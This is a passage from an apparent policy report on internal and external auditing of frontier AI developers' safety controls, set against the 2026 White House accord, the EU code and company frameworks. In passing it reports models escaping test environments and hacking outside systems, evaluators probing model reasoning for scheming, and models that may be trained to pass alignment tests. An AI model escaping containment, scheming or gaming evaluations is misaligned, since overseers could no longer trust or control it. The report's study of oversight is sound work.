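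A company can also audit in response to specific events. In its guidelines for auditing model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to check that company policy lists these events, including updates, retraining and new uses of a model. For unexpected events, Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which give less assurance than a full audit. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may behave better when they expect a review, but that is an advantage before a release. For routine audits, developers could borrow a rule from the PCAOB's AS 2201, under which auditors vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them.

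In continuous auditing, software does the checking. It could, for example, compare every deployment with the list of approvals and alert the auditors when one is missing. Once the software works, it takes little staff time, but the company has to build and maintain it, and somebody has to audit it. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews for governance, triggered reviews for releases and incidents, and automatic monitoring for whatever changes daily. They would also have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that it expires when those conditions change.

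### What the auditors may see

The IIA expects internal auditors to have unrestricted access, but at an AI developer an auditor's laptop could become a target for spies. Gomez and colleagues therefore match the auditor's access to the question the audit has to answer. Organisation charts, policies and board minutes show who is supposed to make decisions, and sharing them carries little security risk. Written procedures show how a control should work, but an attacker could also learn from them.

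Auditors need interviews, incident records and walkthroughs to find out whether people follow the procedures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Logs, code and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are the most sensitive information. Auditors need some of it to judge a model or its security, but little of it to judge a decision.

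With tiered access, general auditors read governance documents on the company's ordinary systems, while a few technical specialists examine sensitive data in a clean room. The clean room is a separate computing environment with no outside network connection. Users cannot copy anything out, and the system records what they do. A company can also limit how long access lasts and how many queries an auditor may make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an evaluation firm, read the internal reasoning of two models to look for signs of scheming.

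That case is evidence that a developer can give outsiders access to very sensitive material. It does not show how well clean rooms prevent leaks, or how many faults auditors miss under such limits. Auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance if the company withholds evidence they need.

### Did the company follow its own framework?

Suppose a developer released a new model on 15 September, and its board asks internal audit whether the company followed its safety framework before the release. This is a question of compliance. Whether the framework is strong enough is a separate question that needs different evidence.

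The auditors first have to decide what counts as following the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment among the elements that developers commonly include, and METR's (2025) example framework for a hypothetical developer sets points at which staff must test a model. Real frameworks can be vague about both. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, critics argued in 2026 over whether OpenAI had followed its framework before a release. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and two commentators who examined it disagreed. Auditors can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing with the board on what the framework means before they look at any results.

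Auditors also need to know who had the authority to decide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to make this clear, and urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group. If a company allows overrides, auditors can at least check that the company records them.

Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise into controls that a reviewer can test. For this developer, the auditors and the board agree on four:

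| Promise in the framework | Test for each deployment | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test a model before broad use, including use inside the company | They finished the required tests on the same version, before more than 100 people had access | Test reports, version identifiers, access records |
| The safety committee decides whether to deploy | It decided before broad use began, and had the results at least two working days earlier | Committee papers and minutes |
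| The committee considers objections | Each written objection received a written answer before the decision | Minutes and messages |
| Only the chief executive may override the committee | Any override was in writing, and the board heard of it within a week | Override memos, board minutes |

The first promise covers internal use because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An audit that covered only the public release would miss that period.

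One release cannot show whether a fault recurs, so the auditors also look at the previous 12 months. They take the list of deployments from the access records, because these include any that bypassed the committee. The list has 20 entries: four public releases, four new models opened to staff, and 12 updates. The auditors examine all eight entries in the first two groups. Each file takes days to read, so they examine only six of the updates: the three with the largest gains in ability and three chosen at random from the other nine. If two of those nine had bypassed the committee, the random sample would miss both 42% of the time. The auditors should therefore draw weaker conclusions about updates than about new models.

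For each of the 14 deployments, the auditors compare dates and version identifiers, then read what the committee read. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, advises that a sign-off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control worked, so the auditors look for signs of an actual review, such as a member who questioned a surprising test result and got an answer.

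The auditors interview the tester who ran the evaluations, the engineer who opened access, the product manager who set the launch date, the committee's members and the chief executive. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because a release raises the value of their shares. Auditors can help them speak openly by interviewing them privately and by speaking to junior staff before their managers know the questions. The auditors then check what they hear against the records.

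### From the finding to the repair

The September release passes all four tests, but the auditors find that staff began using the model before the committee approved it. Access records show that the first employees got access on 3 August, and the committee did not decide until 7 September. When the auditors show their draft to management, the engineering lead proves that only 40 people had access in the first week. The auditors correct the period from 35 days to 28. They find one similar case, in February, that lasted 12 days. In both cases the engineering lead opened access without asking the committee, and nothing in the access system prevented it.

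The auditors rate the finding on a scale the board has already approved. A high rating means that a dangerous model could come into broad use without the required decision. A medium rating means that another control would probably have caught the problem, and a low rating means that only the records are at fault. As with a material weakness in finance, the rating depends on what could have happened, so it is not lowered because later tests found nothing dangerous. The auditors rate this finding high because the company logged how staff used the model but nobody reviewed the logs. A medium rating would have been reasonable if someone had reviewed the logs every day and had been able to cut off access.

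The main part of the report to the board could fit in a paragraph:

> The company met the framework's requirements before it released the model on 15 September, but not before it opened the model to staff. About 1,200 employees used the model for 28 days before the safety committee approved their access, and a similar lapse lasted 12 days in February. The auditors rated this finding high. By 30 November, the engineering lead will put in place a block on broad access without a committee decision. The auditors examined 14 of 20 deployments and did not assess whether the safety tests were good enough. These conclusions no longer apply if the company changes the framework or the committee's powers.

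The board must also decide whether to delay anything until the repair is done. Homewood and colleagues describe three policies: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. The last gives the strongest incentive to comply, but a trivial fault could hold up a release. Here the board could forbid broad internal use of the next model until the block works, which would cause little delay if the committee meets earlier.

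In December the auditors check the repair. They have an engineer request access to a harmless test model for 101 people without a committee decision, and confirm that the system blocks the request. They also find out who can turn the block off. They keep the finding open until a real model has gone through the new procedure, because a block that works in a test may still fail during a rushed launch.

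### What an outside evaluator could use

An outside evaluator reviewing the same release could use some of this work instead of repeating it. No one appears to have tested this at an AI developer, so the conditions here come from finance.

Internal auditors need enough competence for the use the evaluator intends to make of their work. AS 2605, in the passage the IIA quotes, ties the assessment to the "intended effect" of that work. An auditor who can match version identifiers and read minutes is competent to establish when the committee decided, even if they could not design a test of hacking skills. The evaluator should check for this competence in the working papers, which have to show how the auditors built the list of deployments and what they saw in each file.

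To judge the auditors' objectivity, the evaluator would want to confirm that they report to the board and that none of them worked on the release or the framework in the past year. It should also ask who chose any outside specialists, and whether the auditors own shares whose value depends on the release. If the answers cast doubt on the auditors' objectivity, the evaluator should run its own tests, though it can still take the 28-day finding seriously.

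The third test is risk. Checking dates takes little judgement, so the evaluator might recheck three of the 14 deployments, examine two of the six updates that the auditors skipped, and accept the rest if everything matches. It should read the objections to the September release itself, because deciding whether an answer was good enough takes judgement and a wrong decision could be serious. It also cannot simply reuse the internal auditors' interviews. Employees who spoke to them in confidence did not agree to speak to an outsider, so the evaluator needs its own access to staff.

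If the developer hands over only the final report, the evaluator has no basis for doing less work of its own. METR faced a milder version of this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report. It relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions, and indicated where the evidence was strong or limited. Internal auditors could strengthen such a review by first checking the answers against records.

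Like an accounting firm, an AI evaluator should always decide the most important questions for itself: whether the safety tests could have revealed a dangerous ability, whether the safeguards are adequate for the abilities found, and whether the evidence supports its conclusion. It should also judge for itself how serious the 28 days were, because the internal auditors graded them on a scale that the company's board had approved.

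## What AI developers have committed to and built

In September 2026, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia promised the US government that they would have both outside evaluators and an internal team check their safety controls. Whether the internal team amounts to internal audit depends on details that each company will decide.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the executives who signed for their companies were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.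 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

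Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of controls and audits. Each has a rough counterpart in finance:

| Layer of the accord | Counterpart in finance | What the layer's wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls over what models can do and how they behave | Internal control over financial reporting | A yearly published conclusion by management; certification by top executives |
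| An internal team that checks the controls | Internal audit | Independence from management |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The accounting firm's attestation | A common standard; a published opinion |
| An independent committee of the board | The audit committee | The power to hire and pay the outside auditor |

The second layer goes further than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which does not require internal audit. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company must "empower an internal team" to ensure that controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. The team does not have to be independent of management.

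The fourth layer partly makes up for the omission by requiring the board committee to oversee and receive reports from both the teams that run the controls and "the internal and external auditors and evaluators". The drafters therefore seem to have thought of the second-layer team as a kind of internal auditor and expected directors to hear from it. But the staff who run the controls report to the same committee, so reporting to it does not make a team independent. The wording does not settle who appoints the team's leader, sets their pay or can dismiss them.

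A developer could satisfy the second layer in two ways. Its head of safety, who runs model monitoring, could pick some of her own staff to check that monitoring and then send the committee a quarterly summary. Or the committee could appoint a chief audit executive, approve the audit plan and receive the findings directly. Only the second arrangement is internal audit, because in the first the head of safety can soften a finding about her own work before any director sees it.

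The team must also ensure that problems get fixed, which is compatible with objectivity only if it does not design the repairs itself.

The third layer has weaknesses that would matter even if a company's intentions were good. The accord sets no common standard for the work of the "auditor or evaluator", so one company could commission a year-long examination and another a two-week test of a single model, and both could claim to have met the third layer. The quoted wording also does not require the result to be public, whereas section 404(b) requires this of an accounting firm's opinion.

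Stan's report on the accord gave 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal teams and hiring outside auditors, so a company that had not done so by early December could still meet it.

### What critics object to

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as deliberately light-touch and sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

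Desai's question of who will audit the AI auditors applies directly to the third layer, because AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB. The gap is real, although Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from a licensing system that favoured established firms.

Four days before the signing, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a claim that can turn out to be false, and Cotra thinks AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are too vague to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

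Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses about the risks and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy the practices that work, scientists outside the industry could join in, and readers could judge whether the evaluators were any good. Cotra's employer, METR, does this kind of investigation, so it has an interest in the argument too, although it is a nonprofit.

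Her objection is strong when the question is whether a model is safe, but weaker for much of what a second-layer team would check. The team can definitively answer whether a monitoring system was running in August, or whether staff could use a model before the safety committee approved it. The developer's own rules are enough to audit against in these cases. But if a developer never writes down what a control is for, nobody can tell whether it is "operating as intended".

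According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives could also have dismissed warnings from an internal team that answered to them. If the team had answered to a board committee, it could at least have taken the warnings to directors, though the directors might have dismissed them too.

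### The EU code and US law

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter covers responsibility for systemic risk, roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

Companies that sign must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles these risks, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The last three correspond closely to the three lines. The assurance is given to the management body "in its supervisory function", which at a US company means the board of directors, or to another suitable independent body.

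The code names internal audit but does not strictly require it. It lists an internal audit function as an example of an internal assurance provider, and a company allocates responsibilities to such a provider if it has one. One arrangement that counts as compliance is to give responsibility for assurance to someone such as a chief audit executive or to a board subcommittee, with support from an internal audit function or an equivalent. A company without internal auditors can still comply, but it would have to explain what does the same job. The code is clearer than the accord about who should receive the assurance, and it treats assurance as separate from supporting and monitoring risk management.

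Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Neither of the two best-known US state laws on frontier AI requires internal audit, and no federal statute requires it for AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and its use of outside assessors, but the company decides what these are. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

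The California law could still make internal audit binding, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promises that internal auditors will test the safety controls every year, that promise becomes a legal duty. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to keep the promise vague.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary safety framework. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit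 Trust.

This is a self-assessment, since managers decide whether the risks are acceptable. Directors learn more from it than they would from a Sarbanes-Oxley assessment, because they see the objections as well as the conclusion. The board and the trust normally receive the report after management has approved it. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

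In one of two provisions that come closer to audit, Anthropic promises to "regularly conduct an internal review" of how it carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy does not specify who does the review, how often, or who reads the result. If the Responsible Scaling Officer's staff do it, they are reviewing their boss's work. The officer allocates resources for the policy, interprets its wording, and approves decisions to develop or deploy models, so an independent reviewer would have to examine the officer's decisions.

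Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review of its "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" about once a year. The reviewers could find, for example, that Anthropic published a Risk Report a month late, but they would not assess whether the report's risk assessment was correct.

At least one internal review has found lapses. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) describes a review, published in October 2024, of its first year under the policy. Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

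The late evaluations were probably harmless. The missing techniques are more serious in principle, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic had disclosed them in an internal report and considered it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. But the company assessed its own lapses, and one of its responses was to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six. That may have been sensible, since Anthropic said that rushing made evaluations worse. An internal auditor could have told the board whether the evaluations were late because the three-month interval was too short or because staff worked too slowly.

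Anthropic's rules for employees who report breaches of the policy are more specific. Staff can report anonymously to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not answer to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. These rules specify who receives reports, which the promise of internal review leaves open, but they only work if an employee notices a breach and decides to report it.

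Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research to a specified degree. Anthropic's own judgement can therefore determine whether outside review is required. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to ask for a review even when these conditions are not met, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

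### Anthropic's stock listing and its board

Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 brings it under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in stages. The SEC does not require a newly public company to publish management's assessment of its financial controls, or the accounting firm's attestation, until its second annual report. If Anthropic's financial year ends on 31 December, its first annual report, due in early 2027, can omit both. The first assessment would then appear in early 2028 and describe the controls as of 31 December 2027. The attestation would be due at the same time unless the SEC changes its rules first, because Anthropic is far too large for the current exemption. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's reports from the start, but their certification omits some statements about internal control until the first assessment.

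The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed ones a year to set it up, while Nasdaq does not require one. In practice, a company preparing its first assessment needs people to test hundreds of controls, and it usually uses internal auditors.

None of this requires anyone to test safety controls, because section 404 covers only the accounts. Basu noted a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Anthropic could truthfully report that its internal control over financial reporting was effective even if its monitoring for misuse stopped working for a month.

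The listing could even draw internal auditors away from safety. Sarbanes-Oxley work already takes up much of internal audit's time at many companies, and it may take more at a company doing it for the first time. A board that wants one team to cover both safety and financial reporting would have to reserve hours for safety in advance.

Anthropic's board is unusual because shareholders do not choose all of it. The company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to eventually choose a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

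If internal auditors found a dangerous lapse, such directors would be more likely to listen than a board that answers only to investors. Under the scaling policy, the trust receives regular briefings and copies of the Risk Reports, but it is not guaranteed the results of the internal review or the yearly outside review. The trustees might therefore learn about a lapse mainly from the managers responsible for it.

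### Outsiders with employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic linked this to the White House accord and wrote that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic.

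The new terms are a clear improvement on the old ones. Under the earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a fairly light review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted the review, but readers have no way of learning about a review that a company has blocked.

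METR published its first results with greater access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider had examined management's evidence and publicly disagreed with part of its assessment, which is much of what people want from an external auditor.

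For the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

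These evaluators resemble both kinds of auditor in some ways:

| | Accounting firm | Outsourced internal auditor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests against | Published standards | The company's rules and the board's questions | Anthropic's claims and METR's own view of the risks |
| Access | Whatever its opinion requires | Continuous, if the board backs it | Close to an employee's |
| Main reader | Investors | The board | The public |
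| Can the company cut the report? | No | It should not | Yes, but METR can disclose the cuts |

METR is not an external auditor in the Sarbanes-Oxley sense, because it gives no formal opinion against a common standard and no regulator inspects its work. Redaction alone would not disqualify METR, since an accounting firm's opinion contains far less evidence than METR's reports do. Investors can accept a short opinion partly because the PCAOB inspects the firm's files and the firm risks penalties for bad work. Readers of a redacted METR report have to rely on METR's reputation, which Cotra wants to avoid.

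METR, which has desks at Anthropic, resembles the examiners whom US bank supervisors station inside large banks, except that it works under an agreement with the company rather than legal authority. It is not an outsourced internal auditor, because it publishes its findings and nothing in the announced arrangement makes it answer to Anthropic's directors.

The same six people would be doing outsourced internal audit if a committee of Anthropic's board chose the questions and received an unredacted report before management could edit it. If they instead tested fixed claims against an agreed standard and published an opinion, they would be close to external auditors. One team should not do both for the same controls, because it would be relying on its own work. Anthropic's internal reviewers also should not skip a monitoring system on the grounds that METR has looked at it if METR has only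 read the company's description of it.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially. Those rules don't cover friendship or the wish to keep access. Evaluators who share an office with the people they evaluate may grow friendly with them, and an evaluator whose influence comes from exceptional access has a reason to protect that access. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's independence is harder to defend, because in 2025 it formed a partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients.

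EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that the quality of an assessment depends on expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it has an interest in how companies choose evaluators.

### The other developers

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years. They publish management assessments and outside attestations of their financial controls, and each has internal auditors overseen by the board's audit committee. They therefore already have people who know how to test a control and report the result to directors, though these people do not necessarily examine AI safety.

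Microsoft has made the clearest commitment to internal audit, the third line, although it did not sign the accord. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) puts the company's handling of dangerous capabilities under its general governance procedures, which include independent internal audit and board oversight. It is unclear whether the auditors have yet examined how the company applies the framework and, if so, whether they looked at the safety tests themselves or only at the paperwork.

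Under Google's safety framework, internal councils review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. The councils can challenge the product teams, but they are second-line bodies because they take part in management's decision. Meta's 2025 framework likewise leaves decisions to senior leaders. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could replace the directors on the independent committee that the accord calls for.

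OpenAI has a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to hold back a model. The committee is close to the accord's fourth layer and has more power than most audit committees. But it needs its own source of information, and OpenAI does not appear to have described an internal audit function that would provide one. Basu reported that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its stock listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay also postpones section 404's requirements.

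SpaceXAI, for which Musk signed the accord under the name xAI, has disclosed the least and did not take part in the earliest joint exercise in outside evaluation. In that exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions. These four signatories tried a version of the third layer months before they promised it in the accord.

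| Company | Promised for AI safety | Documented | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The accord's four layers; regular internal review; yearly outside review of procedures | One internal review from 2024; several METR reviews | Who does the internal review and who receives it |
| Google | The accord's four layers | Internal audit of finances; internal safety councils; METR pilot | Whether internal auditors examine safety |
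| Meta | The accord's four layers | Internal audit of finances; METR pilot | Whether internal auditors examine safety |
| Microsoft | Internal audit of how it applies its framework | Internal audit of finances | Whether an audit has taken place and how deep it went |
| OpenAI | The accord's four layers | Board safety committee; METR pilot | Who checks the controls for that committee |
| SpaceXAI | The accord's four layers | A published safety framework | Who would fill the second, third and fourth layers |
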